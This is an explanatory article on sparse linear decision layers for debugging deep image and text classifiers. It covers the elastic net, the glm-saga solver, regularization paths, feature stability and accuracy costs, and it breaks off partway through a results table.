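# Sparse linear decision layers on deep features: building classifiers that people can debug, and judging whether they can

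## What a sparse decision layer is and what it is for

A sparse decision layer is a final layer of a neural network classifier in which most weights are exactly zero, so each class's score depends on only a handful of learned features. It is meant to let people inspect what the classifier uses to recognise a class, since they can go through five or twenty features but will not realistically go through two thousand. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) developed the idea for large image and language classifiers, and several later designs build on its software or use its method as the baseline to improve on.

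### A classifier in two parts

Most deep classifiers end in the same way. All the layers but the last turn the input, a photograph say, into a list of numbers. Each of these numbers is a deep feature, which is high when a certain pattern is present in the input and low when it is absent. Nobody chooses the patterns; they come out of training. The last layer then adds the features up, once per class, with a different set of weights each time. Wong and colleagues call the two parts the "deep feature extractor" and the "decision layer". With f for the vector of features, W for a table of weights that has one row per class, and b for a list of constants, one per class (the biases), the decision layer computes

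z = Wf + b

For a single class and n features, this comes to

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + b

The scores in z are the logits, which can take any value. The softmax, a fixed formula, turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. The class with the highest logit therefore has the highest probability.

This last step appeals to people who want to interpret a network because the features don't interact in it. All the complicated computation happens earlier, in the extractor. If a feature has a weight of 0.5 for a class, each unit of that feature adds 0.5 to the class's score, whatever the values of the other features.

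An ordinary decision layer is too large for a person to check. ResNet-50, an image network from 2016, is still the usual test case in this literature. Its feature extractor produces 2,048 maps on a 7 × 7 grid, each showing how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the image. (*Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses the network, lists these sizes.) In the PyTorch code for this family of networks, the extractor's last step averages each map to one number, and a single linear layer follows. ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so the decision layer holds 2,048 × 1,000 weights, a little over two million. Every class uses every feature, so a reader who spent one minute on each feature would need 34 hours for a single class, and would then have to keep 2,048 judgments in mind at once. *QPM*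 (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) typically allows five features per class, because people can consider only about seven things at a time.

Researchers routinely refit a network's last layer while keeping the earlier layers fixed, a procedure called linear probing. *RePack then Refine* (2025), for instance, fits an ordinary dense layer for 1,000 classes on frozen image features. A sparse decision layer is fitted in much the same way, but with a penalty on the weights (the elastic net) that pushes most of them to zero.

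### Four features and two classes

Suppose a classifier uses four features to tell gulls from crows and, generously, that we already know what each feature responds to. The second column below gives the feature values for a photograph of a gull over the sea. The other columns show two alternative decision layers for the same features.

| Feature | Value | Dense: gull | Dense: crow | Sparse: gull | Sparse: crow |
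|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White plumage | 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Black plumage | 1 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Open water | 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Branches | 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bias | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

On this photograph, both layers give gull a score of 1.8 and crow a score of 0.4, which the softmax turns into a probability of about 80% for gull.

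A reader who looks only at the dense layer's largest weight for gull will conclude that white plumage identifies a gull, which is plausible enough to raise no alarm. Seeing the effect of water takes some arithmetic. Water has a positive weight for gull and a negative one for crow, and its value here is high, so it moves gull ahead of crow by 3 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 1.5 points. White plumage contributes 1.4. Black plumage and branches together favor crow by 1.5 points, so gull wins by 1.4, which is less than water alone contributes.

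In the sparse layer, the gull column has two entries, and the entry for water is more than three times the entry for plumage, which is odd enough to check. If water is set to zero, as in a photograph of the same gull in a car park, the gull score drops to 0.3, below crow's 0.4. The dense layer makes the same mistake, with 0.6 for gull and 0.7 for crow, but the fault is much easier to spot with two numbers than with eight. Water here is a spurious correlation, meaning that it predicts the label in the training photographs without being part of what "gull" means.

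With four features, anyone can also do the arithmetic for a dense layer, but with 2,048 the sum has a term for each feature, and looking only at the largest few can mislead. Wong and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer on a classifier of positive and negative sentences. The dense layer's second most prominent feature for positive sentiment responded to words with a negative meaning, while the sparse layer's top features responded to positive words. For the ImageNet class "quill", the sparse layer's features seemed to correspond to things like a feathery texture and a glass bottle in the background. A reader might want to question the bottle feature, since a quill can appear without a bottle.

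*CI-CBM* (2026) describes a real case close to the toy example, an image classifier that learns new classes in stages and bases its final layer on scores for named concepts. Without the sparsity penalty, the classifier still labelled a sample image correctly, but each of the top-ranked concepts contributed only marginally and the many remaining concepts together supplied most of the score. A person could therefore say very little about how the classifier reached its prediction.

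The toy example makes the method look better than it is, because its numbers happen to make the two layers agree on both photographs. In practice, a sparse decision layer turns the old features into a new classifier, which will disagree with the original on some inputs. If someone finds a fault in the new classifier, they need a separate test to tell whether the original shares it.

### Debugging as the aim

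Wong and colleagues aimed at debugging, which they regard as a more practical intermediate goal than explaining a network completely. They wanted tools that help designers "uncover unexpected model behaviors", at least partly automatically. They complained that experts had found most of the known faults through long studies. These studies showed, for instance, that detectors of skin lesions relied on irrelevant visual artefacts, and that comment filters used mentions of identity groups to detect toxicity. As deep learning spreads into new fields, there will not be an expert study for every classifier.

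This aim is modest, which matters when judging the method. A full account of a network would have to explain the extractor, and a sparse decision layer on frozen features leaves the extractor as opaque as before. The weights do not show how the network gets from pixels to "open water", or even whether "open water" is the right name for that feature. This may not matter much for debugging. Knowing that the gull classifier relies heavily on water is enough to find its fault.

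Within these limits the description is exact, unlike many explanations, because the sparse layer itself makes the predictions. A feature with zero weight for a class cannot affect that class's logit. Some other methods approximate a network with a simpler model and then explain the simpler model, which leaves open whether the two behave alike.

### Why explanations of single predictions are not enough

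Many tools for explaining classifiers work on one prediction at a time. A saliency map colours the pixels that most affected an image's score. LIME fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. Norrenbrock and colleagues call this local interpretability, as opposed to global interpretability, which concerns a model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

The difference matters when nobody suspects the fault. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a ResNet-50 that uses a hospital tag in radiographs to detect knee arthritis. A saliency map can highlight the tag only if she happens to open a radiograph that has one.

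Adebayo and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training models to depend on signals they had planted, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from one to five whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some participants used a saliency method, a ranking of influential training images, or a test for concepts that the user names in advance. In a control condition, participants saw only the predictions. None of the methods was effective in revealing the planted signal to participants who did not already know about it. Among those who did, only the concept test showed evidence of working, and only for visible signals.

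In a sparse decision layer, by contrast, the weights for a class are the same for every image. The argument is that if a feature for hospital tags carries weight for arthritis, a reader who goes through the list for arthritis will find it even without suspecting a problem. Adebayo and colleagues did not test sparse decision layers, so their result is a reason to want a better method but not evidence that sparse layers are better. The reader also still has to recognise the tag in a picture of the feature. Existing methods did especially badly with blurred backgrounds, and it is far from obvious that reading a list of features would work any better there.

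### Three claims that can come apart

The case for sparse decision layers rests on three separate claims: that they are accurate, that people can read them, and that reading them helps people find something new. It is easy to mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for another, but a layer can be accurate without being readable, or readable without helping anyone find anything new.

The easiest claim to measure is that a sparse layer classifies nearly as accurately as a dense one. How close it comes depends on how few features each class may have. Wong and colleagues lost little accuracy on ImageNet with 20 to 30 features per class. In their comparisons at five per class, Norrenbrock and colleagues found a large loss unless the network was trained further to suit the layer. The question also applies to newer networks. *DINO-QPM* (2026) puts the same kind of layer on a vision foundation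 model, a large network trained on images for general use.

Sparsity does not guarantee that people can understand the features that remain. It limits how many features a reader has to look at, but each one may still have several meanings. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, trained a classifier with five features per class on a mixture of bird and car photographs and found polysemantic features, some of which responded to both certain birds and certain cars. A reader who saw only the birds would give such a feature a sensible name that was wrong at least half the time.

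The boldest claim is that a sparse layer helps people find faults in a classifier that they would otherwise miss. This is hard to test because it requires a comparison with people who have the dense layer, another tool, or no tool. Wong and colleagues showed that people can guess a classifier's predictions much better from the features in its sparse layer than from those in a dense one. That is good evidence of understanding, but guessing what a classifier will do is a different task from noticing that it does something wrong. A list of faults that researchers found using a sparse layer does not establish the claim either, unless somebody checks whether they would have found those faults without it.

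Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, use the same split, with an extractor that scores concepts and a final layer that is typically sparse and linear. An expert marks the concepts that the classifier should not use, and further training reduces its dependence on them. In their view, this kind of design does not prevent shortcuts but makes them visible, so that a user can remove them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), however, describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

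### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from six datasets. The image experiments mostly use ResNet-50, and the text experiments use BERT, a language model from 2018.

- ImageNet: about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to musical instruments.
- Places-10: ten kinds of scene, among them ski slopes, laundromats and volcanoes, from the larger Places365 collection.
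- CUB-2011: 200 kinds of bird, with about 6,000 training photographs and human annotations of 312 visible attributes.
- Stanford Cars: 196 types of car, with about 8,100 training photographs.
- Stanford Sentiment Treebank: sentences from film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative".
- Wikipedia toxic comments: reader comments with labels such as "toxic", "threat" and "insult". Wong and colleagues balanced the test set, so that guessing scores 50%.

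The bird and car collections have roughly 30 and 42 training photographs per class, compared with nearly 1,300 for ImageNet. They are useful because neighbouring classes often differ in one visible detail, so a reader can check a short list of features against that detail. For example, the Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird look almost alike, but the Bronzed Cowbird has a red eye. The five-feature classifier in *QPM* separated the two species by a feature that responds to the eye, although no one had specified which part of the bird to use.

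## Fitting the layer

Fitting a sparse decision layer starts after the network has been trained, and mostly uses ordinary statistics. The designer runs every training example through the frozen extractor once and stores the resulting features. For ImageNet, this makes a table of 1,281,167 rows and 2,048 columns, about 10.5 GB at four bytes per number, and the images are no longer needed. The designer then standardises each feature by subtracting its mean over the training examples and dividing by its standard deviation, so that it has mean zero and variance one. Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training examples for validation and fitted the layer to the rest at a hundred penalty strengths, starting with one strong enough to make every weight zero. They then used the validation examples to pick one of the hundred models.

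Standardising the features changes what their weights mean. A standardised feature is zero when its pattern is as strong as average and negative when the pattern is absent, so a positive weight for "open water" lowers the gull score of any photograph without water. Features from new photographs must be standardised with the training set's means and standard deviations. Dividing each weight by its feature's standard deviation and adjusting the bias to match gives the equivalent weights for the raw features.

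### The objective

With N training examples, the fit minimises

−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ + λ Σₖ Σⱼ [ α |wₖⱼ| + ½ (1 − α) wₖⱼ² ]

Here pᵢ is the probability of the correct class for example i, and wₖⱼ is the weight of feature j for class k. The term with the logarithm is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers. An example adds 0.22 to the sum if its correct class has a probability of 0.8, and 2.3 if that probability is 0.1. The rest is the elastic net penalty. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the cross-entropy, and α sets the penalty's mix of absolute values and squares. The penalty does not include the biases.

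At α = 1 only the absolute values remain, which statisticians call the lasso, and at α = 0 only the squares, which they call ridge regression. Wong and colleagues used 0.99. The documentation of their software, PyPI's *glm saga* page, gives 0.8 and 0.99 as typical values. (The notation is a trap for anyone who goes back to the origin of the penalty. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, let α run the other way, so that their α = 1 is ridge regression.)

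The penalty also settles an ambiguity in the softmax. Adding the same amount to a feature's weight in every class changes no probability, so weights of 0.5 for three classes and 0 for the other 997 fit the training data exactly as well as weights of 0 for the three and −0.5 for the rest. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, worked out which version has the lowest penalty. If the penalty uses only absolute values, it is the version whose median weight across classes is zero. In this example that is the one with three nonzero weights, which also has the lowest penalty at α = 0.99.

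### Why weights land on exactly zero

For a weight of 0.01 with α at 0.99, the slope of the absolute-value part is 0.99λ and the slope of the squared part is 0.0001λ. As the weight shrinks, the squared part's slope shrinks in proportion, while the absolute-value part's slope stays at 0.99λ until the weight reaches zero. A squared penalty alone therefore makes weights small without removing them. With the absolute-value part included, a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if moving that weight away from zero initially lowers the cross-entropy at a rate above 0.99λ.

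The sharp corner at zero makes it hard for stochastic gradient descent to set a weight to exactly zero. This standard way of training networks takes a small downhill step on one random batch of examples at a time. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, λ is 0.1, and a weight of 0.004 has no effect on the cross-entropy. The slope of the penalty moves the weight by 0.0099, past zero to −0.0059, and the next step moves it back to 0.004. The weight keeps alternating like this and settles on zero only if the learning rate shrinks towards zero, which is slow. Wong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of this kind that took about four hours for one value of λ. Their solver fitted a hundred values on the same problem in 33 minutes.

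The way round it is to take the gradient step on the cross-entropy alone and handle the penalty afterwards. Call the provisional weight after the gradient step β, and the learning rate γ. The proximal step replaces β with the value w that minimises

½ (w − β)² + λ₁ |w| + ½ λ₂ w²

where λ₁ = γλα and λ₂ = γλ(1 − α). If w is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives w − β + λ₁ + λ₂w = 0, so w = (β − λ₁)/(1 + λ₂), and this is positive only if β exceeds λ₁. If w is negative, the same calculation gives w = (β + λ₁)/(1 + λ₂), which is negative only if β lies below −λ₁. For any β between −λ₁ and λ₁ there is no solution on either side, and the minimum sits at the corner, w = 0. In short, the step pulls each weight towards zero by λ₁, sets it to zero if it would cross over, and then shrinks whatever is left by a small proportion.

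Wong and colleagues misprint this rule. Their condition for the negative case reads β < λ₁, without the minus sign, and Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, reproduce the error in an appendix. It matters to anyone who codes the rule from the page. With the settings above, λ₁ is 0.0099 and λ₂ is 0.0001:

| Weight after gradient step | Correct result | Result as misprinted |
|---|---|---|
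| 0.050 | 0.0401 | 0.0401 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 0.0159 |
| −0.004 | 0 | 0.0059 |
| −0.030 | −0.0201 | −0.0201 |

Under the misprinted rule, a small positive weight grows, a small negative one changes sign, and almost no weight becomes zero. Friedman and colleagues print the rule correctly. The released software includes tests that compare its output with that of solvers in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, so the error is probably confined to the papers.

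### glm-saga step by step

glm-saga combines the proximal step with SAGA, a gradient method from 2014 that removes most of the noise of small batches. For each example it keeps a record of the residuals from the last time that example came up. A residual is the predicted probability of a class, minus one if the class is correct. All weights and all stored residuals start at zero. In their timing test Wong and colleagues used batches of 512 examples, and for each batch the solver does the following:

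1. Compute the new residuals for every example in the batch.
2. Multiply them by the example's features, which gives the new gradient, and multiply the stored residuals by the same features, which gives the old one.
3. Move the weights against the batch average of the new gradients, minus the batch average of the old ones, plus a running average of the stored gradients over the whole dataset.
4. Apply the proximal step to the weights, leaving the biases alone.
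5. Store the new residuals and update the running average.

The subtraction reduces noise near the optimum. Even at the best weights, a single batch's gradient pulls the weights away, because a batch with many gulls differs from one with many crows. In plain stochastic gradient descent, this keeps the weights jittering. In SAGA, the old and new gradients of the same batch become nearly equal as the weights settle, so they cancel and leave something close to the gradient for the full dataset. The learning rate can then stay fixed.

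The solver stores only one number per example and class, the residual. Each example's gradient is its residuals multiplied by its features, and the features are already on disk, so the solver can recompute the gradient. For ImageNet, the residuals take about 5 GB. Storing the full gradients would take about 10.5 TB, because there are 1.28 million of them and each has 2,048 × 1,000 entries. Wong and colleagues report that the table of residuals fits easily in GPU memory.

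This saving requires moving the squared part of the penalty out of the gradient and into the proximal step. The remaining objective may then lack the curvature (strong convexity) that the published convergence proof for batches assumes, so the proof does not strictly cover glm-saga. Wong and colleagues found that glm-saga still converged well with little tuning.

### The regularization path

The series of fits starts at the smallest λ for which every weight is still zero. With all weights at zero, the slope of the cross-entropy for a given feature and class is, ignoring sign, the class's share of the examples times the feature's average value within that class. A weight becomes nonzero once this slope exceeds λα, so the starting λ is the largest slope divided by α. Suppose each class makes up a thousandth of the examples, and the largest slope comes from a feature that averages five standard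 deviations above its overall mean within some class. That slope is 0.005, and with α = 0.99 the fits start at λ = 0.005/0.99, or about 0.00505. At that point the layer consists only of biases and predicts the class frequencies for every input.

From there, following Friedman and colleagues, the solver works through 100 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, down to a thousandth of the first. Each value is about 7% below the one before. Each fit starts from the previous solution, and this warm start leaves little to compute because neighbouring solutions are close together. Friedman and colleagues mention cases in which computing the whole path down to a small λ took less time than solving for that λ directly. By default, the software adds a final fit with no penalty, which gives an ordinary dense layer for comparison.

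Features enter the path at different points as λ falls. Wong and colleagues treat early entry as a rough sign of usefulness, and in the ImageNet and Places-10 networks they examined, the features that entered early for a class seemed to match its meaning better. This is an observation from examples, so it is best taken as a hint about which features to inspect first.

The solver also needs a rule for when to stop fitting at one λ and move on to the next. One rule ends the fit when an iteration changes the weights and biases by no more than 0.0001 in total. According to Wong and colleagues, this is enough for most problems, meaning that the number of nonzero weights no longer changes. On ImageNet, progress varies too much from batch to batch for this rule, so they stopped when the training loss had failed to improve by more than 0.0001 for over five passes through the data. The PyPI page describes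 this "lookbehind" rule as more accurate but slower.

### How long it takes

The obvious rival is glmnet, the package of Friedman and colleagues. It uses coordinate descent, which solves for one weight exactly while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next. Each update depends on the last, so the work does not spread easily over the thousands of parallel units of a GPU. Wong and colleagues timed both solvers on features that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet computes for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each computed a path of 100 values with α at 0.99, this time down to a ten-thousandth of the largest λ. Times are in minutes:

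| Examples | glmnet | glm-saga |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 17 |
| 4,000 | 39 | 19 |
| 5,000 | 58 | 22 |
| 50,000 | 776 | 33 |

For a couple of thousand examples, glmnet is the better tool. With 50,000 examples, it took nearly 13 hours, about 24 times as long as glm-saga. Fitting the whole regularization path on ImageNet took glm-saga roughly six hours.

The two solvers ran on different hardware, glmnet on a six-core Intel processor and glm-saga on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, so the factor of 24 reflects differences in both algorithm and hardware. But faster hardware alone would shorten all the times by a similar factor. It would not explain why going from 5,000 to 50,000 examples multiplied glmnet's time by 13 and glm-saga's by only 1.5. The graphics card was only 10–20% busy, which suggests that the test was too small to show its full speed.

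### How fitting goes wrong

A common mistake is to skip standardising the features. The penalty depends on the size of the weights, and a feature that varies over a wide range needs only a small weight to have an effect, so it is penalised less. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted the lasso to four public datasets, dividing each feature either by its standard deviation or by its largest absolute value. The two scalings led to different selected features, and on one dataset the five features with the largest weights under the first scaling all had weights of zero under the second. In a decision layer, the symptoms would be that most of the chosen features have large variances and that the selection changes when the designer standardises and refits.

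Standardising the features has its own bias. Larsson and Wallin show that the lasso shrinks a yes-or-no feature more when it is rarely on. After division by the standard deviation, the quantity that has to clear the threshold is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of examples in which the feature is on. For the same true effect, a feature that is on in 1% of examples starts with about a fifth of the signal of one that is on in half of them. For the elastic net, they found no rescaling of the features that removes the bias, and they recommend adjusting the penalty feature by feature. Their derivation assumes linear regression with uncorrelated features, and deep features are not yes-or-no, so it is unclear how far the result carries over. If it does, debugging could be harder, because a feature for something a designer wants to find, such as a hospital tag that appears in few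 radiographs, may enter the path late.

If validation accuracy is still climbing at the smallest λ, the path stopped too early to reach the best model. The default settings of glmnet can cause this because, as *ParaDeAl* (2026) describes, it may end the path once the fit to the training data has nearly stopped improving. If the solver leaves each λ before converging, the number of nonzero weights depends on the tolerance as well as the penalty. A quick check is to tighten the tolerance at one or two points on the path and count again. The PyPI page recommends letting the learning rate fall less along the path if progress stalls, and more if the path is unstable. It gives two different defaults for that setting, 1 and 50, so it is worth choosing a value explicitly.

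The very sparse end of the path is the hardest to use. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, used glm-saga with α at 0.99 to describe single neurons as weighted sums of named concepts, and called it "hard/unstable" to reach solutions with around five concepts. They instead took the concepts with the ten largest weights in the glm-saga fit, added them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the model, and refitted the weights without a penalty. Refitting also undoes the shrinkage that the penalty applies to every surviving weight. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock and colleagues took a solution with at most ten features per class and deleted the smallest weights until five were left. Both fixes are sensible, but the resulting model is no longer a point on the path.

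### Would a refit choose the same features?

Correlated features cause the problem that matters most for interpretation, because it doesn't show up in the accuracy figures. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other and the class needs a total weight of 0.6 on them. The lasso's absolute-value penalty is the same for weights of 0.6 and 0 as for 0.3 and 0.3, so the lasso has no unique solution. The elastic net's added squared penalty favors the even split, since 0.3² + 0.3² is half of 0.6². Zou and Hastie proved that any strictly convex penalty, including the elastic net with α below 1, gives identical features identical weights.

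Real features are never exact copies, and at α = 0.99 the squared penalty is only a weak tie-breaker. In this example, the even split lowers the total penalty by about 0.15%, so a slight advantage in fit for one feature will outweigh it. Zou and Hastie also bounded the difference between the weights of two correlated features, provided both weights are nonzero and have the same sign. The bound is inversely proportional to the strength of the squared penalty, so moving α from 0.5 to 0.99 at the same λ makes it 50 times looser.

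The lasso tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Friedman and colleagues expect an elastic net with α just below 1 to behave much like the lasso, but without the erratic behaviour that extreme correlations cause. Wong and colleagues write that the squared part of the penalty will make highly correlated features become nonzero together along the path, but this seems too optimistic for their setting of α = 0.99. If a bird classifier has two features for red eyes, a reader may see only one in the list and conclude that the other is irrelevant. The list may also contain a feature for ponds where one for ducks would have done almost as well.

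How often the choice flips is an empirical question. The random seed should matter little when the features are frozen, because the objective has a single best set of weights for any α below 1, and the order of the batches affects only how the solver gets there. Resampling the data is the harder test. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, simulated 100 datasets, each with 100 observations and 1,000 features in five correlated groups, where only one feature per group had any effect. They refitted on 100 random halves of each dataset and scored the agreement as

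Φ = 1 − (average of sⱼ² over all features) / [ (q/p)(1 − q/p) ]

Here sⱼ² is the variance across refits of an indicator that is 1 when feature j is selected and 0 when it isn't, q is the average number of features selected, and p is the total number of features. The score is 1 if every refit selects the same features, and about 0 if the selections agree no more than they would by chance. The plain lasso had the lowest median score of the five methods in their main comparison.

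Nouraie and colleagues treat a score of 0.75 as excellent. For a class that uses 20 of 2,048 features, a layer would score roughly that if 15 features came back every time and the other five were drawn at random from the rest, so a quarter of the list would still be left to chance. The simulation is harsher than most decision layers because it has ten features per observation, whereas ImageNet has over 600 examples per feature and the bird collection has about three. More data may not fix this, since Nouraie and colleagues cite earlier theory showing that the lasso can fail to separate relevant from irrelevant features at any sample size if the correlations are strong enough.

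The paper's own method sets each feature's penalty using a ranking that accounts for correlations, and it reached a median stability score of 0.75. A competing method was more stable but selected the wrong features. Any fixed preference among features, even a bad one, raises the stability score.

A popular alternative, stability selection, keeps only the features that recur in a large share of refits on subsamples. It handles correlated features badly. If three features carry the same signal and each refit picks one of them, each is selected about a third of the time and may fall below the threshold. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) gives a simulated example in which proxies for a strong signal ranked below many weak features, although any one of the proxies would have predicted better. For a decision layer, it makes more sense to group correlated features beforehand and count how often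 each group is selected.

Direct measurements on deep features are scarce and easy to misread. *Magnification-Invariant Image Classification via Domain Generalization and Stable Sparse Embedding Signatures* (2026) held out one image magnification at a time and compared the small sets of features selected on the remaining ones. For the baseline network, the sets had almost nothing in common. This would be alarming if the features were frozen. If the network was retrained for each split, the overlap would be low even if the layers relied on the same patterns, because feature 17 of one network has no particular relation to feature 17 of the next. *Take 5* reports that accuracy with five features per class varied by only a few tenths of a percentage point across runs on the bird photographs, but two layers can be equally accurate with different features.

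The problem arises earlier when the features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the feature vector as a few active entries of a much larger dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds can learn substantially different dictionaries, and that automatic labelling can produce plausible names even for features that do not recur. Retraining the autoencoder with a new seed can therefore change the list for a class before anyone refits the decision layer.

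### Limiting the number of features directly

Designers usually want the best layer with at most k nonzero weights (an L0 constraint), and the absolute-value penalty is a stand-in for that constraint. For a long time, the constrained problem was too slow to solve exactly. The standard method is branch and bound. It splits the problem by forcing a feature in or out, computes a limit on how good any solution in each branch could be, and discards the branch if that limit is no better than the best solution found so far. When no branches remain, the best solution found is guaranteed to be optimal.

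Certifying the best set of features became much faster in 2026. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) reports tests on synthetic regression problems with ten features to select. With 2,000 candidates, close to the size of a ResNet-50 layer, the new method certified the best ten in 16 seconds, while the commercial solvers MOSEK and Gurobi took about 13 and 35 minutes. With 16,000 candidates, it took two and a half minutes, while Gurobi had not finished after two hours and MOSEK ran out of memory. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, process many branches at once on the GPU, for a further speedup of 10 to 100 times over processing them one at a time. *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (2026) uses a similar approach.

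None of this replaces glm-saga for ImageNet yet. The regression problems in those timings have a single output and as many examples as features, while an ImageNet layer has over a million examples and a thousand outputs coupled by the softmax. A designer could fit each class against all the others separately, but that would produce a different classifier. *QPM* does choose features for all classes by discrete optimisation, but as one stage of a design that also retrains the network. A parallel solver is also not necessarily faster over a whole path. *ParaDeAl*, which offers parallel solvers with sparsity constraints, starts every fit from zero with all features included, while glmnet reuses the last solution and sets most features aside before each fit.

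The exact methods may be more useful for judging a feature list than for producing it. Liu and Lodi's software can collect the Rashomon set, which is every set of k features whose loss is close to the best. Running it on one class at a time would show which features appear in all the good solutions and which have substitutes. A reader who worries about the glass bottle feature in the list for "quill" could then check whether an equally good list exists without it.

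## Choosing how many features each class may use

glm-saga returns a hundred decision layers that range from empty to nearly dense, and the designer has to choose one. The natural aid is a plot with features per class on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis and one point for each layer on the path. On the left the curve is steep, because each class still lacks features it badly needs. Further right it flattens, because new features mostly repeat what the layer already has. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy is 58% at five features per class, around 72% at 20 to 30, and 74% or 76% with all 2,048, depending on whose copy of the network one starts from. The first couple of dozen features do nearly all the work, so a designer who wants a readable layer will look for a point just to the right of the bend.

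Wong and colleagues made this a rule by choosing the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was at most 5% below that of the best layer on the path. They describe the threshold as illustrative, and the same drop matters more on some tasks than on others. On ImageNet, where guessing scores 0.1%, a layer that drops from 74% to 69% loses about a fifteenth of its advantage over guessing. On the balanced toxicity tests, where guessing scores 50%, one of their classifiers for severely toxic comments scored 63%, so a five-point drop would remove more than a third of its advantage.

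The rule also relies on validation examples from the training set. The extractor had presumably already learned from them, which would make the classes look easier to separate than they are in new data, so the rule may underestimate the loss of accuracy. The test results are consistent with this, since accuracy fell by 5.9 points on Places-10 and 8.5 points on one toxicity task, more than the rule seems to allow. The toxicity tasks may have another problem, because Wong and colleagues describe balancing only the test set. If over 90% of the validation comments were harmless, a layer that never flagged anything would score above 90% and might well pass.

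*ESSI* (2026) uses a similar rule to choose which features of a sparse autoencoder to keep for detecting a given concept. It keeps the smallest number with which a simple classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy it has with every feature, up to a maximum of 64. It finds that number by binary search, which assumes that accuracy never falls as features are added, and it logs each number it tries so that a user can check. Choosing from a regularization path doesn't require that assumption, because all hundred layers are already available to compare.

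### Three ways to count features

The plot shows features per class, but understanding the whole classifier also requires knowing the total number of features, and explaining one prediction requires knowing how many features contributed to it. A classifier can have few features by one of these counts and many by another. *QPM*, by Norrenbrock and colleagues, compares several classifiers for the 200 kinds of bird. Two of them, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, learn typical image parts and use these as their features. The QPM method retrains the network to suit its decision layer.

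| Classifier | Features per class | Total features | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6 |
| glm-saga, frozen features | 5 | 809 | 78.0 |
| PIP-Net | 12 | 731 | 82.0 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | 79.4 |
| QPM | 5 | 50 | 85.1 |

The glm-saga layer spreads about 1,000 weights over 809 features, so at least three-quarters of those features apply to only one species. A reader can review the features for one species quickly, but almost all the features for the next will be new. In QPM, each feature applies to 20 species on average. ProtoPool has fairly few features, but every class uses all of them. On ImageNet, glm-saga with five features per class still uses 1,627 features. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 27 hours, compared with 34 for the dense layer.

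The number of features needed to explain a single prediction depends on what is being explained. A class's logit depends only on the features in that class's list. Explaining why the layer chose gull over crow takes both classes' lists, which is up to ten features if each class uses five. The probability of gull depends on every feature that any class uses. *FaCT* (2025), which explains a network's scores through learned concepts, separately reports how many concepts are active in an image and the much smaller number that supply 80% of the positive contributions to one logit. On ImageNet, accuracy rose with the number of active concepts, and reaching the same accuracy took more concepts when they came from earlier layers of the network.

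Very few features per class can be a bad sign, because the extractor may already have done the classifying. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for ResNet-50, and with the newer set Norrenbrock and colleagues found that glm-saga could reach 66% accuracy on ImageNet with just 1.1 features per class. In the newer network, an average of 7.4% of a feature's activation falls on its top class, compared with 0.6% in the older one, which they used for their experiments. (An even spread over 1,000 classes would be 0.1%.) From a layer like that, a reader could learn that the score for "Doberman" comes from a Doberman feature, which explains little about the decision.

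### What sparsity costs when the features stay frozen

Wong and colleagues applied their rule to image classifiers and a sentiment classifier. The "robust" networks in the table are ResNet-50s they trained to withstand small pixel changes designed to cause errors.

| Task | Dense (%) | Sparse (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03 | 72.24 | −1.79 |
| ImageNet, robust | 61.23 | 59.99 | −1.24 |
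| ImageNet, wide ResNet | 77.07 | 73.48 | −3.59 |
| Places-10 | 83.30 | 77.40 | −5.90 |
| Places-10, robust | 80.20 | 77.80 | −2.40 |
| Sentiment | 91.51 | 90.37 | −1.14 |

They also used two BERT models that detect toxic comments. One of them, Debiased-BERT, was designed not to treat mentions of identity groups as a sign of toxicity.

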